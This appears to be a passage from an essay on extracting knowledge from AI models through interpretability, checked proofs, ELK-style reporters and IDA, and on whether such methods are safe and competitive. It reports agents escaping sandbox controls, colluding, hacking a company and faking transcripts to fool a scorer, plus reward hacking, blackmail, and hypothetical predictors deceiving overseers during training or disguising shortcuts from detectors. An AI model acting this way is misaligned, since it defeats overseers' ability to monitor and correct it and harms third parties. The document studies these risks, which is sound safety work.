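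### Turning internal states into words

Language models may offer a shortcut, because they already connect their internal states to human words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that produces a list of words for the activation at any point in a model's processing.

The lens measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to write, both immediately and later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation in layer ℓ at position t, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. The researchers calculate the average effect of the first on the second over a thousand texts:

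$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and convert the result into words as the model's last layer normally does. An activation might make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging filters out these effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model use the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the set of patterns the lens can find the J-space.

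One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", so the word reflected something the model was using to reach its answer.

Other readings come closer to expert knowledge. When a model reads the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens can show the protein's biological function, and when it reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the lens shows "ERROR". But people could tell that these readings were correct because they already knew the answers. The examples show that the model can identify a protein's function, but they aren't presented as discoveries. If a lens showed a function for a protein that nobody had studied, biologists would have a hypothesis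 to test.

The method has revealed new facts about models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario where earlier models had, which looked like a sign of good character. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt, and when Anthropic suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Nobody could have learned this from the original answers. It is very useful to developers, but it is knowledge about Claude, not about the world. The same is true so far of what has been learned from the natural language autoencoders described earlier, which write whole descriptions of activations.

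Two limits make the lens a poor tool for finding superhuman concepts. It can return only words that the model already has, and in its basic form only those that the model stores as a single unit. An idea like AlphaZero's bishop detour has no such word. The lens might return "sacrifice" and "space", which is about as much as the chess researchers learned by mapping connections between concepts. Kim and colleagues point to one possible remedy, which is to add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train that word to stand for a concept that people lack. People would still have to learn what the word means.

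The other limit is coverage. According to Anthropic, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds only a few dozen concepts at once. When researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model could still write fluently and pull facts from a passage, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

The lens can miss practical skill, as an experiment with a Spanish text shows. Researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the text was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish therefore didn't depend on the pattern that people could read. Similarly, the translator can choose between "tu" and "vous" but can't give a rule. If a model's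 superhuman skill is of this kind, a lens that reads only what the model is ready to say may miss most of it.

### Knowledge that a model writes out

A more direct way to get new knowledge from a model is to ask it to solve a problem and write out its answer. In mathematics, some answers come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Without such a proof, a result remains unverified until mathematicians check the argument themselves.

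Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote a checked proof. If a stranger claims that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of whether the stranger is honest or how they found them. Lean does something similar for whole proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in an exact language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a permitted rule. A correct kernel rejects an invalid step, however persuasive it sounds.

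Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model's unexplained prediction to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as the oracle's track record. People can trust a checked proof without knowing the track record of whoever produced it. A checked proof also avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments described in the previous section, because the kernel checks every step and no judge has to guess which one is wrong.

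People still have to trust that the kernel has no relevant bugs, and they have to agree with the axioms. They also have to confirm that the formal theorem matches its title. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If an author defined "prime" to include every odd number, the statement would be easy to prove and Lean would accept the proof. So people have to read the definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

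Few other fields can check claims the way mathematics checks proofs. A proof depends only on its axioms, while the claim that a drug prevents strokes depends on what happens in patients' bodies. A computer can check the arithmetic in a trial, but somebody still has to give people the drug and wait. Economic policies are even harder to test, because a country can't try both options under the same conditions. Software falls between mathematics and these fields. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the Rubik's Cube program that also sends phone signals would pass if the specification didn't forbid them.

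A model can also write down true results without conveying what it used to find them. In the earlier example, Ramanujan's results were easier to check than his intuition was to reproduce. A written proof gives one route to the theorem, but the sense of which routes were worth trying stays in the network. Mathematicians might recover some of that sense by studying many of a model's proofs together, much as the grandmasters studied groups of puzzles. They would be extracting knowledge from the model's outputs and doing the interpretation themselves.

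People can gain knowledge from a model without reading its internals when a computer can check the model's answers. This weakens the practical case for pure microscope AI, at least in mathematics. It weakens the safety case less, because written answers are hardest to trust in fields where nobody can check them.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People can sometimes use a model's knowledge without reading or checking it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak supervisor provides imperfect training answers for a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor. The weak supervisor stands in for the people who will one day have to supervise a superhuman system.

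In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4. GPT-4 consistently outperformed its supervisor. When the researchers also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where the supervisor disagreed, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It recovered much less of its ability when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

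The method can work because the strong model has most of the knowledge it needs, so the weak answers mainly have to show it which task to do. Suppose a weak model marks arguments as valid or invalid and gets 20% wrong at random. Validity is still the simplest pattern behind its marks, and a strong model that already represents validity may learn to use it. But if the weak model's mistakes come from approving every long argument, the strong model can learn to do that too. Human mistakes are often systematic in this way, since people tend to be fooled by the same things.

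Anthropic's nine research agents later found methods that let a weak supervisor bring out nearly all of a stronger model's ability in one setting. The methods had uneven results in other settings, so nobody yet has one that works generally.

The measure also wouldn't work for a superhuman model doing work that nobody can grade, which is where people need it most. To calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, researchers must know the right answers and the best score that the strong model could reach, and they would know neither. Because the share recovered describes what the model does, it could also reach 100% without people learning anything.

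### How small the share is

Nobody can measure what share of a model's knowledge people have extracted, because researchers have no agreed way to count what a network knows. Barez and colleagues list several problems with the features that sparse autoencoders find, including duplicates and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A count of features therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

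Players improved on eight concepts from AlphaZero. As a crude estimate, if each of the 412 extra directions at the end of the network's main body counted as one concept that human games lack, those eight would be about 2% of the superhuman part of that layer. They would be about 0.1% of all 8,269 directions in AlphaZero's games. Both figures are probably too high, because a network can represent more concepts than it has directions, the study looked only for concepts that form straight lines, and players can do better on a few puzzles without mastering the concept.

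AlphaZero also plays only one game. A large language model has learned about almost every subject that people write about, but the readings described here have mostly recovered familiar concepts or facts about the model itself. The network in the earlier example had a billion features. If one in a thousand held something that people didn't know, and researchers had extracted a hundred of those, they would have 0.01% of the new knowledge. A hundred is a generous guess for the number of findings that have come from a language model's internals and that others have confirmed as new.

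## Is it safe to train the model and trust what is extracted?

A model has to exist before anyone can inspect it, so extraction carries some risk even if the interpretability tools work perfectly.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model it never meant to release, running with fewer safeguards than its public products. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)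 reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had been working on impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

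OpenAI thinks training may have contributed to the attack. During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The first message from one agent to others appeared during training, two months before the attack. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. An audit just before release would have come too late, which is a reason to audit models throughout their development, as *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* recommends.

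The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training again in September. Over the summer, agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, for example by reposting public financial records on the internet. They did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

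All of these incidents involved agents with tools, so they provide little evidence about a predictor that people only inspect. OpenAI blames the July attack on reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. A predictor that learns from a fixed record has no tasks to cheat on, no tools, and no other agents to write to. The incidents therefore don't weaken the safety argument for microscope AI, which is that training never rewards a predictor for its effect on people.

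The incidents do give us less reason to expect developers to keep a superhuman predictor in that condition. A company could turn its predictor into an agent by adding rewards and tools, as companies already do with language models, and so could anyone who stole the weights. Inspecting a very large network may also require AI auditors, which need tools and access to the model. In July the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI provided so that they could install software, and auditors would need similar services.

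### Goals inside a predictor

A predictor without tools could still contain a process that pursues a goal. A network can better predict a grandmaster's next move if it can evaluate which moves are strong, and better predict what a scheming politician will write if it can infer what the politician is planning. A network that does this contains a search for ways to reach a goal, although it uses the result only to make a prediction.

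In their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues mention other ways this could happen. A network with limited computing power might learn goal-directed rules for deciding what to compute next. It might also learn new ways of learning, or pick up habits of thought from its data.

Most such processes would be harmless, because their goals matter only within a forecast. A process with a lasting goal of its own would be more dangerous. It might forecast accurately throughout training to avoid being changed, then give a false forecast when that would persuade people to connect it to the internet. Training scores only the forecasts, so this process would look the same as an honest predictor during training.

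Nobody knows how likely this is. A lasting goal doesn't improve a predictor's score any more than plain forecasting would, and it takes up capacity that the network could use to forecast better. The July agents are weak evidence either way because they had learned from rewards for completing tasks.

Christiano and colleagues have what they call a rough hope of dealing with such a process by extracting its knowledge as well. People would learn that knowledge and leave the process itself out. But if the process optimizes for something that is simple only in its own concepts, people could have its complete model of the world and still not see whether one of its plans was dangerous. They would first need a reliable way to translate its concepts into theirs.

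### Two reporters for one vault

The SmartVault example shows why a reliable translation is hard to get. The predictor has to represent any tampering with the camera to forecast the video. Developers could try to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence and hope its answers are also true for scenes that people can't.

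Training could produce either of two reporters. Let s be the predictor's internal state, v the video it forecasts and a the planned actions. For a question q, the two answers are

$$R_{\text{translator}} = A\big(q, T(s)\big) \qquad R_{\text{simulator}} = A\big(q, H(v, a)\big)$$

where A reads the answer off a set of beliefs. T(s) is what the predictor knows, translated into human concepts. For example, the predictor may store what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. T checks where the diamond's points are and picks one of these. H(v, a) is what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The direct translator therefore reports what people should believe, and the human simulator reports what they would believe.

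| Scene | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in view of the camera | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A robber clumsily hangs a picture in front of the camera | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake | Diamond is gone | "No" | "Yes" | No |

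The reporters differ only on the last scene, where people can't supply the right label. They get identical scores on everything else, so training on this data wouldn't favour the translator. Human mistakes would give the simulator a higher score. If people mislabelled 100 of 10,000 training scenes, the translator would lose points for answering those 100 correctly, while the simulator would repeat the mistakes and lose none.

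This problem also affects researchers who only read a model's internals. Suppose they look for where a medical predictor represents that a patient has a certain disease, and they use doctors' diagnoses as labels. The predictor may represent both the disease and the diagnosis, and the researchers could easily find the diagnosis and mistake it for the disease. The AlphaZero study avoided this problem because its examples came from the program's own search instead of from people, but then nobody could say precisely what the concepts were.

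### Attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy with a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a consistent situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. A single such situation defeats the remedy, however unlikely it is. They chose this strict standard because methods that work on human-level models might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace them.

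One approach is to get correct labels for scenes that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, deceive the people watching, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others will get the answer wrong, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter would do as well as the translator until the AI used a flaw that depends on physics no human knows.

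AI could help people learn the physics, for instance through amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this help is honest and as good as it can be. The breaker still wins, because training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training assistants to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why proteins fold as they do. This is a serious objection to combining the two routes. A perfectly aligned amplified team could still know less than the model it questions, unless developers were willing to spend much more on the team.

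Imitative generalisation was supposed to close this gap by searching directly for the knowledge that most improves people's predictions. Its counterexample is that the best model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that model would predict the video very well but would not know how to answer the question.

Other remedies are meant to make training produce the translator even though both reporters fit the data. Christiano and colleagues analysed several of these, and the public sent in more after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, though most of the proposals took approaches it had already considered.

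| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a simple reporter | The simulator needs a whole model of human thinking, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough, the dictionary is the longer of the two |
| Prefer a fast reporter | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Finding the answer in a huge model may take longer than imitating a person |
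| Prefer a reporter that uses early stages of the predictor's work | The predictor works out that the theft happens before it works out the whole video | It may work out that people will be fooled even earlier |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | The simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes too fast to see | Situations that look similar in the predictor's internal state may be very different |
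| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can pass on the information in code, through its choice of words |
| Penalise stories that don't fit together | The simulator reports tampering in one scene and denies it in a nearly identical one | A more careful simulator can keep its stories consistent |

The preference for early stages fails when a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point the predictor has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter trained to answer early can use that predicted belief to answer "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

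A series of robberies shows why developers might require similar answers for similar situations. In each robbery, the robber puts a false picture in front of the camera in half the time the last one took, starting at one second. By the tenth attempt this takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, but a simulator would report a theft in the ninth and no theft in the tenth. To penalise this, developers need a measure of how similar two situations are. Comparing the predictor's internal states could mislead them if it stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change the internal state but would greatly change the situation it describes.

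These counterexamples show only that each remedy could fail. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that even the simplest training would produce an honest reporter, because translating the predictor's knowledge may be the most natural way to answer. They were more hopeful about the preference for speed than about the other remedies, since they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which the translator would be reliably faster. Most of the counterexamples need a predictor with very strange concepts, so they are a stronger argument against trusting reports from a vastly superhuman model than against trusting those from a model slightly above human level.

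### Secrets in real models

Experiments with real models have mostly tested an easier problem. In the tests described earlier, explainers and AI investigators found some of the secret words and hidden behaviours, but researchers had planted all of them and knew the answers. The secrets were also things people already have words for, such as "moon" and flattery. We can learn something from these results about getting past concealment, but almost nothing about translating a concept that people lack.

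The July attack was a case that nobody had planted. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI over six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The agents often stated their aims. They also recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. The investigators were therefore able to extract a dangerous system's objective by reading ordinary English.

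However, they did so weeks after the attack. The evidence had been available in readable form since May, but no monitor or person at OpenAI picked it out and understood its importance. OpenAI has since made its monitor better at recognising the behaviours involved in the incident. It did this with hindsight, so the monitor will probably do less well on the next kind of misbehaviour.

### Training a model to satisfy the tools

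Reading a model's reasoning or internals works best when training has given the model no incentive to disguise them. In an essay quoted in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah and his co-authors proposed rewarding a model for making the right decision for the right reasons, much as teachers ask students to show their work. As mentioned earlier, they warned that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people who use the tools.

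This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a dishonest shortcut adds 3 points to a model's training score, but brings a 10-point penalty if a detector recognises it. The model loses 7 points if it keeps the shortcut unchanged, and neither gains nor loses if it drops it. But if training can change the shortcut's internal form so that the detector misses it, and this lowers the score by only 0.1 points, the model gains 2.9. Training then favours the disguised shortcut. Training may never produce the disguise, but people can't use the detector to check, because it raises no alarm whether the shortcut is disguised or gone.

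Developers can protect some of their evidence by keeping certain tools out of training and using them only for checks. The same applies to chains of thought, because penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat may teach it to stop writing down such plans. However, developers face strong pressure to train on every available signal, because a signal that reveals misbehaviour seems obviously useful for training.

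The July agents tried to falsify evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful fakes, in which an agent ran a different command from the one on record. The fakes were small, and wherever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They didn't seem interested in changing their chains of thought. That is reassuring about these models, but they may have lacked interest only because they didn't think the scorer's verdict depended on what they wrote there.

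### Showing that nothing is there

Finding a dangerous mechanism is much easier to confirm than its absence. If researchers think they have found the part of a network that produces deception, they can switch it off and see whether the deception stops. If they find nothing, either the network is safe or they missed something. How much a clean result should reassure them depends on how likely the danger was to begin with (p) and how often their search would find it (s). If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that a network with a clean result is dangerous is

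$$\frac{p(1 - s)}{1 - ps}$$

With p = 10% and s = 90%, a clean result lowers the risk to 1.1%. If 90% of training runs produce a dangerous model, a clean result from the same search still leaves a 47% risk. This matters for Olah's suggestion that developers who find a problem discard the model and train another. At that rate, if they retrain until a model passes, about half of the models they accept will be dangerous.

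Nobody knows s for a mechanism that nobody has seen. Researchers can measure how often they find the flaws they plant, but they can only plant flaws they can imagine. There is also a theoretical limit on what anyone can guarantee. The Alignment Research Center points out that many experts think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. A network could in principle contain such a program, though there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce one.

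A complete and faithful explanation of every part of a network could show that a mechanism is absent, and such an explanation may be feasible for very small networks. For large ones, people have only partial explanations, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Even a complete explanation of one network might not show what several copies would do together. In July the agents divided up their work and passed goals to one another on a shared message board. Inspecting the model beforehand might have revealed a willingness to cheat or to help other agents, but it couldn't have revealed the plan to attack Hugging Face, because the agents worked that out together over several days.

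Testing a model's behaviour has the same weakness, since developers can check that it does X but not that it does only X. Orgad and colleagues doubt that such tests could ever rule out a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. They seem right that inspection adds something, as long as it catches some models that the tests miss. Most of that benefit would be lost if a model learned to pass both.

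### Harm from true knowledge

Even if the model is safe and the extracted knowledge is accurate, someone could misuse that knowledge. For example, knowing which molecules damage human cells would help someone design a safer drug or a poison. Microscope AI leaves decisions to humans, so it doesn't protect against people who choose to do harm. Developers can switch off an agent or restrict access to it, but they can't recall a discovery once people have read it.

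Knowledge of the models themselves has the same problem. If researchers can find the part of a network that makes it refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can remove that part. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability. According to Hubinger, Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress in general but was willing to bet that the benefits would be larger.

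People can also do harm by applying a true finding they don't understand. Suppose the hospital's predictor has learned that patients who have blood tests at three in the morning are more likely to die. This could be true because staff test patients at that hour only when they are very ill. A manager who moved all the tests to the afternoon would save nobody and might delay urgent treatment. The predictor's forecasts would have been accurate as long as the hospital kept its old routine.

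This mistake is easy to correct because anyone can guess why doctors order tests at night. With an unfamiliar concept, people might know only that it had predicted well so far. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to study biology is to train large networks on it, and people might understand only that the networks predict well. A doctor with such a network would know which patients were at risk but might not know which treatments would help.

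### How much trust each method requires

Methods for extracting knowledge from a model differ greatly in how much people have to trust the model. This table lists them starting with those that require the least trust.

| Method | What people have to trust |
|---|---|
| Have a computer check the model's proof | Nothing about the model, only the checking program and the wording of the theorem |
| Test the model's claim by experiment | That the claim has no harmful consequence outside what the experiment measures |
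| Read internals with tools kept out of training | That the network doesn't happen to represent something important in a form the tools miss |
| Read internals with AI readers, or with tools used in training | Also that the readers are honest, or that training removed the flaws and didn't disguise them |
| Ask a trained reporter | That training produced the direct translator and not the human simulator |
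| Learn from the model in conversation | That a model able to predict what its student will believe doesn't use this to mislead |
| Carry out the model's plans without understanding them | That the model wants what its users want and is competent to achieve it |

The order is approximate. A reporter trained on a narrow question with many reliable labels may deserve more trust than a poor tool for reading internals. Every method also depends on the model being trained without an accident. A proof checker, for example, can't stop an agent from breaking out during testing.

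Knowledge can move up the table after people extract it. If the extracted claim is that a drug prevents strokes, doctors can run a trial and then rely mainly on its results. A claim about economic policy may have to stay lower down, though people can still examine the reasons the reporter gives and look for supporting evidence in the model's internals.

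## Which route can keep pace with unsafe competitors?

Carrying out a model's plans without understanding them requires the most trust but takes the least time, so a developer who does this can move faster than one who stops to check. Safe methods therefore have to be efficient and capable enough that developers will use them anyway.

### How much slower could a safe method be?

A safe method can fall behind because it costs too much to train, because the finished system is too slow or expensive to use, or because that system is less capable than its competitors. Doing well on one doesn't make up for failing on another. For example, a microscope for medical data might cost no more to train than any other predictor, but doctors would get nothing from it until someone worked out what it had learned.

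In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a scheme that would train a million predictors and compare their answers, which might make it a million times slower than an ordinary project. Yudkowsky wanted the slowdown to be closer to 20 to 1, because he didn't think any project could get a millionfold advantage over its rivals. Christiano agreed that a factor of a million was unacceptable, and thought even a factor of ten "almost totally doomed". His stricter limit fits AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which reports that he cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AI competitive.

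Both limits are guesses. Yudkowsky also worried that it would be very hard to find even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part, a problem that more computers can't solve.

### The cost of a question tree

Suppose that H, the person in IDA, splits every question into five sub-questions, and that the splitting continues for four levels below the original question. If each question takes one call to a model, the whole tree needs

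$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 \text{ calls}$$

Copies on the same level can work at the same time, so an answer takes only about five times as long as a single call. But it costs 781 times as much, and having three copies vote on every question would raise that to 2,343 times. Nobody could sell such a system against a rival that answers in one call unless the system's answers were far better.

Distillation avoids most of this work because nobody has to run the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues split each question only once per round in their experiments. In this example, A[1] would learn to answer the smallest questions as H would alone. In each of the next four rounds, H would answer larger questions with five copies of the latest model, using six calls per question, counting H's own work as one. A[5] would then replace the whole tree and answer in a single call.

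With 10,000 training questions per round, the five rounds take 10,000 + 4 × 60,000 = 250,000 calls. If people later ask A[5] a million questions, training adds a quarter of a call per question, while running the full tree would take 781 calls per question. If they ask only a thousand questions, training adds 250 calls per question. IDA is therefore much better suited to a widely used assistant than to a system for a few unusual decisions.

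H's own work would be harder to supply. H takes part 50,000 times, and at ten minutes each time, that is about 8,300 hours, or 83 hours for each of Yudkowsky's 100 people. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for H some of the time, especially when it is confident. If it did so 95% of the time, the total would fall to about 420 hours.

This estimate leaves out the training itself and several other drawbacks. The training questions have to include every kind of sub-question that might come up, as well as the questions users care about, and the sub-questions take up some of the model's capacity. A[5] will also answer less well than the full tree, and the team still has to check each new model for misbehaviour. Hubinger warns that models might rarely pass this check. If only a quarter of training runs passed, the team would need four runs on average.

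Some of IDA's extra computation need not lengthen training. In the toy experiments, Christiano and colleagues generated the training data on a second machine while the model trained, so this step added no time. They also had the model process each long text once and reuse the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

However, distillation may reduce safety by compressing the team's work into a model, A[5], that uses far less computation. Hubinger thinks IDA needs this kind of compression to be competitive, but he points out that it could make a model stronger than the models it learned to imitate. The overseer would then have a smaller advantage over that model, or none.

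### Inaccessible information

Even if IDA added no overhead, a rival's model might contain knowledge that no amplified team could work out. Christiano came to see this as a serious problem for his approach. He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right would also report it correctly. For example, we can check what Alice says next, but not what she is thinking. A model that predicts her words may represent her thoughts well, but training it to predict her words doesn't train it to describe her thoughts.

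Christiano worried less about scientific theories than about knowledge like an experienced programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain. Scientific theories postulate things that nobody can see, but they are usually simple enough to write down. The programmer may have no argument except that similar hunches have usually been right. Direct training can produce many such intuitions, because it keeps whatever predicts well. An amplified team works by giving reasons, so it might never reach them, or might reach them only by repeating much of the trial and error that produced them.

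Christiano illustrates the danger with an imaginary company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He thought people who could use only accessible information would lose to superhuman competitors in much the same way.

Inaccessible information could also favor misaligned systems over aligned ones. People want to know whether a plan would really leave them in a good position, which may be impossible to check. A misaligned AI needs only a long-term goal that it can measure, such as its total reward over the next 50 years, and can then use all the information it has to gain power and resources.

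Christiano concluded that amplification or debate probably couldn't solve the problem alone, though he still thought IDA was the best concrete strategy. His argument is informal, and nobody has measured how much valuable knowledge is inaccessible in this sense. Extraction doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because people would still have to extract the model's intuitions in a usable form. One commenter suspected that making a system safe always reduces its performance somewhat. He hoped for a period when nobody deploys powerful unaligned systems and people can use aligned ones to prepare a defence.

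### Tools against agents

Direct training might find this knowledge, but with microscope AI, people have to decide how to act on it. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only provide information will lose to AIs that act, partly because people generally want results. For example, a driver uses a map program to get somewhere, and would often prefer not to drive at all.

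People also slow the system down. Let h be the share of the time that a person takes in some process, and suppose that developers make the rest of it k times faster. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain in speed:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1 - h)/k}$$

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, making the computer's part 100 times faster makes the whole system only 1.98 times faster. No improvement to the computer's part can make the system more than twice as fast, a limit that a rival can avoid by removing the person.

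At first, the person's contribution may justify the delay. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players added a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

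Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to gather and how long to think about it. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. In theory, an agent can always match a tool, because it can learn not to act when acting doesn't help.

One reply is that prediction from fixed data provides most of a modern system's intelligence. This is a good reason to think microscope AI could train a strong predictor. But people who refuse to turn that predictor into an agent could still fall behind a rival who trains the same one and lets it act.

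*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. AI companies have since chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they did so for ordinary business reasons, since users want AIs that can act. It also argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective.

The exception in the post on Olah's views is a coalition with excellent interpretability tools and a strong lead. Such a coalition could rely on microscopes only as long as its lead covered the time people need to understand each finding. That time matters much more for some tasks than for others.

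Suppose an AI agent can stop an attack on a computer network in one minute, but a person needs another 30 minutes to understand the response before approving it. The safer system takes 31 times as long, and the attackers may already have stolen the data. By contrast, a month spent understanding why a molecule might work adds less than 2% to a five-year drug programme.

The number of findings matters as well. If a model produced 100 useful findings each working day, and each took a specialist five working days to understand, a company would need 500 specialists to keep up. Hubinger therefore thinks microscopes could compete mainly where people make a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive. Customers might even pay more to deal with a human decision-maker. Hiring people to make large numbers of small decisions would cost too much.

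### How reasoning models resemble IDA

Developers already use a loop much like IDA's to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent improvements in reasoning largely to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries to solve a problem and a program checks its final answer.

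Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so the right solutions get a reward of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling. Training then makes the right solutions more likely. Models trained this way often learn to write longer solutions, check their steps and abandon approaches that aren't working. This is the simplest form of amplification, in which one agent thinks for longer.

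Distillation gives more detailed guidance than a score for the final answer, which doesn't show where a solution went wrong. The student model writes its own solution, and at every word a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher can be a copy of the student that has seen the correct solution.

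Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found that this works much better if the teacher improves with the student. When they gave the original, unchanging teacher a wrong solution, it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping there, even though it had the correct solution. They then replaced the teacher after every update with a copy of the latest student, and trained the student on shorter versions of its own correct answers. With these changes, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 66% on four sets of competition math problems, compared with about 30% with the unchanging teacher.

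The method in *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) is even closer to IDA because it uses no answer key. A model solves a problem, then solves it again with its previous attempt in view. Training distils these improvements into the model, and the loop repeats. In an idealised version, after n rounds the model's k-th attempt is as good as the original model's (n + 1)k-th. After three rounds, for example, its first attempt matches the original's fourth, and its second matches the original's eighth.

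Real training fell short of this ideal but still saved a lot of work. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.1% on five sets of competition problems with a single attempt and 66.3% after repeated refinement. After distillation, it scored 64.2% with a single attempt, so it kept about two-thirds of the gain without the refinement. Wu and colleagues trained it on the same unlabelled problems they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new problems.

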